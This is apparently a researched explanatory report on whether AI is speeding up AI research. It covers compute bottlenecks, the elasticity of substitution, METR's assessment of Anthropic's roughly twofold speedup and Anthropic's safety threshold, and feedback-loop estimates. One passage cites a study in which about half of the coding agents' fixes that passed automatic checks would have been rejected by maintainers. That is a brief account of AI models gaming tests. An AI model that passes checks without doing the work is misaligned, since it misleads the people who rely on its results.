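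AI tools save researchers time. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set up and launched the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a short and rather vague instruction. Most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* thought the job would otherwise have taken two researchers about two more weeks. Even with that time saved, Luna's post-training still required chips.

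AI can cut machine time only indirectly, by making code more efficient or by finding a smaller or better-chosen experiment that answers the same question. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rise in experiments comes from better tools or more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the added chips may have contributed as much to the record as AI agents did.

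### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went on something other than final training runs. It combined press reports of OpenAI's spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

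Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because they waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs and gaps between runs.

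### Labour in place of compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can also describe how easily labour can replace experimental compute. If researchers who think harder need far fewer experiments, σ is high. If every idea needs a large test run however clever the researcher is, σ is close to 0. A standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute and L is combined human and AI labour. Both start at 1, and the halves give them equal weight. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(½/K + ½/L), so ten times the labour on the same chips gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the research effort. If σ is 1, it becomes √(K × L).

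| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

Whether σ is above or below 1 makes little difference for a small increase in labour, but a very large difference for the increases that full automation might bring. If σ is below 1, adding more AI researchers cannot raise effort beyond a certain limit.

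Giving labour and compute equal weights probably overstates labour's share slightly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. Serving customers took another $2.7 billion, which leaves at most $2.9 billion for staff. If compute has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1.6, 2.5 and 3.5 times the effort in the three cases.

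### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ means for an AI company that has automated its research but has a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as the return to research is above 1. If σ is 1 and labour and computing power have equal weights, the return has to be above 2, because the extra labour contributes only half as much. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI. A company with a low σ could still get a burst of faster progress before reaching the limit set by its chips.

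Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more compute per employee, and much more if compute can easily replace labour. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of chips.

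The first version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes.

The second version counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to run tests close to the size of the largest models, and those models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a test at that size costs ten times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies didn't seem to replace them with labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

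The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so companies couldn't have appeared to cut back on them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It almost certainly did change at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the company used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

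The first result isn't reliable either. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. We can't tell from these 27 observations whether σ is above or below 1.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each as able as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour in total. Computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would get extra chips to run the copies.

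Most of the researchers said the main limit on progress was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of runs was already waiting for chips. The table shows how much faster each researcher thought AI progress would be, and what they expected from two ways of getting more out of the same chips.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
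|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | "Still a boost" | More than fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

Even the most optimistic answer, 20 times, is a small fraction of 900. If the pace of progress were proportional to research effort, answers between 2 and 20 would imply a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, with equal weights. This range is rough because duplicated work and harder discoveries would also slow progress. If the researchers allowed for those effects, their answers imply a higher σ.

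Five guesses from people in the interviewers' own professional networks can't settle the question, especially since all of them predate reasoning models and modern coding agents. They are more useful for showing where informed people disagree. The first researcher expected almost no benefit from smaller experiments, while the third expected them to make experimental work ten times as fast.

### Can experiments get smaller, better or cheaper?

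AI tools should help most with small experiments. The researchers told Forethought that these are usually limited by coding time, not chip time. If small experiments could reliably replace large ones, a company could afford a great many of them. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion in 2024 would have paid for nine repeats of that year's final training runs, or for 9,000 runs a thousandth of the size.

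A company could also choose its experiments better. One researcher suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so picking more of those would get much more out of the same chips. Another thought competent people already choose about as well as the noise in their results allows. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently in TasteVal, which favours the first view, at least for problems with quick feedback.

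Some kinds of progress need little compute. Researchers can improve the prompts and tools around a finished model, or train specialised versions of it, using a small fraction of the compute that the original training took. One interviewee said that a shortage of skilled people limits this specialised training more than a shortage of chips does.

Small runs can mislead researchers because some methods, like the transformer, show their full advantage only at scale. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It improves GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models might have rejected one of the methods behind ChatGPT. More labour could help researchers find the smallest reliable test, but for some methods that test may be very large.

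Getting better at learning from small runs may also give only a one-time gain. If a company learns to predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model this leaves σ unchanged, so a company with a low σ still reaches a ceiling, just later. To keep raising the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small runs.

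Reducing the compute needed for each run has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time to train a language model by 1 per cent, while one of the interviewed researchers thought that improvements to architecture, data, optimisers and numerical precision could each double the speed of experiments. But a method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final training run. If the company spends that saving on a more capable model, a test at the new model's scale takes as much compute as a test at the old model's scale used to. The company then gets a better model but can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

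MiniMax and Z.ai can learn which ideas work from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, so they should be able to skip many failed experiments. Yet Denain and Wu found that both companies still spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. MiniMax's share for final runs was more than double OpenAI's, as one would expect if copying saved experiments, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher. With three companies and wide error margins, this is weak evidence that most of the cost remains even when a company knows what works.

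AI tools probably let a company learn more from each chip. That raises the limit set by computing power, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't remove it. The gains should be largest where small tests are reliable, and smallest in the search for methods whose benefits appear only at full size.

### AI assistants need chips too

The interviewed researchers could ignore the trade-off between running experiments and running AI workers, because the imaginary company got extra chips for its AI workers. A real company has to make that trade-off, so Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute and inference compute as two separate possible bottlenecks.

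In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used to run coding assistants inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but it must have started at 1 per cent or less, because no share can exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would barely affect experiments, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would leave them only half of the compute. OpenAI also cautioned that these figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

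Use has kept growing since then. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. If agents started with 1 per cent of research computing power and their share doubled monthly, it would pass 50 per cent within six months, so growth this fast can't last long unless the stock of research chips grows quickly too.

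How much research effort a company loses by moving chips from experiments to assistants depends on σ. Suppose it gets ten times the labour by giving up a fifth of its experimental compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises to 4.1 times its original level, compared with 4.3 times if the company had kept all its experimental compute. If σ is 0.5, effort rises to 1.5 times instead of 1.8, so the company loses about two-fifths of the gain. If it gave up half of its experimental compute with σ at 0.5, effort would fall to 0.95 times its original level, and the company would have been better off without the assistants.

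OpenAI presumably wouldn't let the assistants' share grow so quickly if it thought research was suffering. The assistants also free some chips. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol made several of the changes that let its models produce more output from the same hardware. The stock of chips isn't fixed either. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although much of that compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

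If assistants keep making people faster, compute should become a tighter constraint relative to labour. OpenAI similarly calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

### The missing experiment

σ is hard to estimate from company records because staff, chips and model size all grew together. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed a more direct test in 2025. A company or funder would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each improved the software. Varying labour separately, for instance by giving only some researchers AI assistants, would show how far labour can make up for a small compute budget. If assistants helped much more when researchers had plenty of compute, σ would be low.

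The differences between the groups would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33 times if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times if σ is 2, and those results would be hard to tell apart in a trial with a few dozen researchers. Ten times the labour gives 1.8 and 4.3 times the effort, respectively, a gap that is much easier to detect.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. They concede that a test at the frontier needs a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. A trial on small models would be cheaper, but as with any small experiment, its results might not hold at larger scales.

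Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still cited the 2025 study on whether experimental compute is a bottleneck. They also asked AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI assistants.

A sudden shortage of chips at one company could substitute for a trial. This nearly happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when new security rules restricted where researchers could run Astra. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. But researchers switched to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total barely changed. They found other uses for the chips so quickly that plenty of experiments must already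 have been waiting.

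## Are the AI companies already improving their models faster because of AI?

A company's staff could work several times faster while its models improved at the same pace as before, if staff still had to wait for chips to run experiments and for reviewers to check new code. Finding out whether this is happening requires measuring the models as well as asking the people who build them. That is hard for outsiders, who see a model only when a company releases it and learn very little about the compute, staff time and AI assistance that went into it.

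METR got a much better view of one company, Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. The findings are hard to check, but CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes them as some of the clearest evidence yet that AI is accelerating its own development.

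### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

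METR saw figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, the number of staff, and how much staff used AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR had reasons to expect no large acceleration. According to the German version of its report, republished by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked speedup would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept a speedup of about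 two times, though some disagreement remained.

### A steeper line since October 2025

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

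Three of the models behind that estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that the one codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Anthropic had already reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). Adding the newer models raised the figure to 1.9.

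The unreleased models matter more than the small change in the number suggests. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He points out that someone could argue for that view from Anthropic's public models alone.

Later models help to show whether Anthropic's progress sped up or one lucky model only made it look that way. Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress never changed, but one model gave it seven extra months' worth of progress. Ten months after October 2025, it would have made 17 months' progress, so its average speed since then would look like 1.7 times the old rate. Two months later, it would have made 19 months' progress in 12, or 1.58 times the old rate. The apparent speedup from a single jump shrinks over time, but the estimate for Anthropic went up.

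The record is still short. The three models finished training within about four months of each other, so they could all have benefited from the same discovery. The earlier figure of 1.7 is also well inside METR's confidence interval, so the rise to 1.9 could easily be noise.

METR published several figures that reflect different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate of the speedup at Anthropic | Times the earlier rate |
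|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Results from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Result when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is if METR's method is right. Changing the method gives a wider range of estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean that progress has hardly sped up.

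### Drawing the line differently

METR began its work ten months after October 2025, so it could only have chosen the date of the break after seeing what happened next. Choosing the date afterward can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Models arrive at irregular intervals and some are much better than the last, so a new trend line that starts just before a big improvement will be steeper than the old one.

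Epoch AI used a more cautious method to study whether AI capabilities had accelerated, fitting seven curves to the data. One was a straight line. For another, it allowed a break and used a statistical rule to set the date and to judge whether the better fit justified the added complexity. Others allowed progress to speed up gradually or gave reasoning models a separate trend line. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up since 2023, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Those data mostly cover the earlier change of pace, but the same comparison would be a good test of the break at Anthropic. A gradual acceleration that began in early 2025 would have different implications from a sudden one that October.

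The speedup is the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate, so it also depends on how well the earlier rate was measured. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was a quarter higher than its scores suggest, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, even if METR has measured recent progress perfectly.

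This may be partly why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' inflated scores could be hiding part of a real acceleration. Understated scores would account for the whole gap only if Anthropic's real progress before October 2025 was about 36 per cent faster than recorded. That would be a large error, but the limitations METR lists don't rule it out.

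The industry as a whole showed no matching acceleration. Epoch AI's public index stayed close to its trend up to September 2026, even though OpenAI and others were also using AI heavily in their research. But an acceleration at one company might not show up in a public index for some time. For example, if a company is 6 points behind the leader and starts to gain 28 points a year while the leader gains 15, it needs more than five months to catch up. Until then, the top score stays on trend.

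So the two records don't contradict each other yet. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as good as METR's estimate implies, the public index should rise faster than its trend once the company releases them or their successors. If it doesn't, AECI most likely overstated the speedup.

### What counts as a better model

METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning ones that a program or a language model can grade. An Associated Press article on NewsBreak contrasts these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define, where progress may well be slower.

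Test scores can differ greatly from usefulness, even in programming. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of a standard test in which AI agents fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic checks. If models get better at passing the checks but not at satisfying the maintainers, their scores rise faster than their usefulness.

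Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises a related suspicion about the jump in Anthropic's scores with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. METR suggests instead that Anthropic may tune its models less than its competitors do. Independent tests of the same models on benchmarks Anthropic has never used would help decide between these two views.

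METR also thinks the index could be wrong in the other direction, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. Revenue is a rough measure of that impact, since customers presumably pay more for models that do more for them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

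The two companies' combined revenue growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, had become a larger part of the total. Revenue also depends on competition and prices, so the speedup gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025, though it doesn't count against it either.

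### How much of the speedup came from AI?

Even if Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast, AI tools might not be the cause. Anthropic could have bought more chips, hired more researchers, or made a discovery that had little to do with Claude.

Many people suspected that the jump came from more compute. Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable estimates of the compute behind recent Anthropic models, but thought Mythos Preview might have used more than the trend would predict. Leaked information had described a new tier of models, called Capybara, that was larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If size explained the jump, progress would slow again as compute returned to its trend.

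METR had the data that outsiders lacked, and it stated with unusual confidence that training compute had not begun to grow faster and so had not caused the acceleration. This is perhaps the assessment's most valuable result, because it removes the simplest alternative explanation. More experimental compute could still explain the acceleration, though, because it can help a company learn faster even if the company trains its final models on the usual amount of compute.

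METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but describes the figure as very uncertain. It based the estimate on interviews, surveys and internal data. Staff reported dramatic gains from AI, and METR thought the interviews and surveys together suggested that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress, though it found the answers hard to interpret.

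AI's share of the acceleration was probably smaller at first. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's code data fits this view, because most of the growth in code merged per engineer came in 2026. If AI had caused nearly all of the acceleration that began in October 2025, most of its effect would have come before most of the growth in AI use.

The 80 per cent figure allows a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up progress. Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, a gain of 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of that gain, or 0.72, then without the recent contribution from AI the company would be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate. AI has therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). Replacing the 1.9 with the ends of METR's confidence interval gives factors of 1.4 and 2.1.

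This is reasonably consistent with what AI appears to do for individual researchers. Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the pace of progress takes labour four to nine times faster. If that relationship also holds for smaller gains, progress 1.6 times faster requires labour about 2.6 to 4.5 times faster. The most careful estimates of labour uplift for spring 2026 were 1.5 to 2.5 times, while Anthropic's staff claimed 12 times in October. If the true figure in October was three or four times, uplift must have grown quickly since spring and staff must have exaggerated it by a factor of three or four, both of which are plausible. An uplift of only 1.5 times would be much harder to reconcile with METR's attribution, and would suggest either that AI's share was below 80 per cent or that the acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

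Almost all of this contribution came from AI helping people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped up their work mainly as an assistant, and CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. However, METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

If METR is right, AI progress at one leading company has nearly doubled in speed while people are still in charge of the important work. Anthropic's February risk report overlooked this possibility, which is one reason METR judged in May 2026 that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

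METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop models from improving over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. That counts against the more pessimistic view that extra labour soon becomes useless without extra chips for experiments. But METR has little confidence in this result, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also couldn't publish the supporting analysis.

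### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster.

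Both reasons are believable, but they leave the public with a conclusion it can't fully check. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that readers got the verdict without the evidence. METR more or less agrees, writing that people will have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, given the stakes.

Mowshowitz thinks the report implies that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, since METR says that some of its most influential findings are missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it all together. The redactions are therefore a reason to give METR's conclusion some extra weight, but not to assume that the hidden evidence proves it.

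Both organisations may have had reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors might like to hear that its research was speeding up. METR depends on AI companies for access, although it doesn't take payment from them. Yet Anthropic's public statements earlier in the year had erred on the low side.

### Anthropic's estimates and its twofold threshold

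Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic has used a twofold speedup as the test, so small differences around that number have mattered a lot.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also said that it had become less confident in this assessment, because its most concrete tests were saturating. (A test saturates when models do so well on it that it no longer registers further improvement.)

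The private version, which METR read, was rather different. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

The public wording was accurate, since a speedup of 1.97 is less than two, but someone who read only that wording might have pictured a speedup of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

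METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but the index does not measure how fast the research is going. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

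Amdahl's law gives a sense of what the index might mean for the pace of research. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74 per cent, or from people doing more of the work that Claude makes quick. The index is therefore consistent with METR's finding that most of the benefit came from assistance, but it can't confirm a figure of 1.9.

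Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still judged that it hadn't met the twofold threshold. Mowshowitz says the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic then said in its share-offering document that it might meet the threshold imminently. Companies use such documents to warn investors about anything that could go wrong, so this warning is weaker evidence than a measurement. Still, the company's position had changed within a few months.

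Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent progress with its own past progress, whatever the cause. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it has added a factor of only about 1.6 since October 2025, which looks comfortably below two.

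But AI was already helping before October 2025, and a comparison with no AI at all has to include that help. If AI tools had already made progress 1.24 times as fast by then, the total speedup would be 2. Nobody has measured that earlier contribution well. METR's trial of early-2025 tools found that they slowed experienced programmers down, which suggests the contribution was small, although the tools improved during the year and the programmers weren't AI researchers. The available evidence can't show whether Anthropic's total is above or below 2, but 1.8 and 2.1 would mean much the same in practice.

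McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

### OpenAI's research tasks

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published figures on its own research, which mostly measure how well its agents do the tasks researchers give them. On research tasks of two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

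Doubling the success rate can much more than double the time saved, because people spend time on the failures too. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and giving an agent instructions and checking its work takes her half an hour. If failed attempts are worthless, an agent that succeeds 23 per cent of the time saves her an average of about 11 minutes per attempt, while one that succeeds 46 per cent of the time saves her about 53. By the same calculation, an agent would save her 15 minutes at the success rate for inference code and nearly two hours at the rate for monitoring training runs.

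We would expect large differences like these if some steps hold back the rest. A researcher who no longer has to watch a training run overnight may still have to write most of the difficult code herself. OpenAI's average success rate could also stay steady while agents improve, because people tend to give better agents harder jobs.

The technology writer Ramez Naam read the results on real research tasks in OpenAI's September 2026 chart as flat, and took this as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion was under way. The later figures weaken his argument for tasks of two to four hours, because they show a doubling in seven months. But he was right that an AI company can report record use of agents while the agents' success on real work barely changes from month to month.

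OpenAI's figures also measure only whether better tools make researchers faster, not whether its models are improving any faster. The company's public models have stayed close to the industry trend since 2024. Research may be getting harder, so that OpenAI needs the extra help just to keep its old pace, or bottlenecks may be limiting most of the gain. To find out which, an outside group would need the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic, with internal scores and compute records going back several years. OpenAI says that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

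## Is the feedback strong enough to keep accelerating by itself?

Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before even if AI's help with AI research were too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. If that feedback has a strength of 0.5, half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the company keeps adding chips and researchers, the rate at which algorithms improve eventually doubles and then levels off.

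No leading company keeps its chips and staff constant, so nobody can directly observe whether the loop has passed the threshold. Researchers have instead estimated the loop's strength from its parts. A calculation published in September 2026 puts today's loop well below the threshold, while one from October puts past trends almost exactly at it.

### Fifteen per cent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

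(return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The last number is 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They got it by comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute.

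For the product to exceed 1, each index point then has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than 15 per cent more productive. An index point is an arbitrary unit, but its size doesn't affect whether the condition is met. If Epoch AI made each point twice as large, each would have to add twice as much effort, but it would also represent twice the improvement.

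Nobody has measured how much effort an index point really adds, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI tools. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spreading that gain evenly over 16 points gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The calculation uses logarithms because the gains compound: 16 successive increases of 9 per cent multiply to about four. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by e^(16/6.5), or about 11.7.

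### How solid is the 9 per cent?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. The table shows how strong the loop would be with smaller uplifts, and if labour and computing power contribute equally to research. With equal contributions and an elasticity of substitution of 1, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort.

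| Uplift over 16 index points | Strength if labour is all of research effort | Strength if labour is half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 times | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 11.7 times | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 times was a reasonable guess for spring 2026, so the strength of the feedback loop was probably below 0.56. The estimate also combines a poll about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

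However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If AI tools gave no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold uplift came in the last eight, the recent gain would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

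The answer depends just as heavily on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in February 2026, the return is about 2.1. At that return, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and the fourfold uplift exceeds it.

But tenfold growth fits badly with the other numbers in the calculation. The best models have gained about 15 index points a year since 2024. With a slope of 6.5, that gain requires a tenfold yearly increase in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. If training compute grew 4.5-fold, algorithms improved only about 2.2-fold, which gives a return of 0.7 and a threshold of 21 per cent. Training compute may have grown more slowly than that in recent years, in which case algorithms would account for more of the gain.

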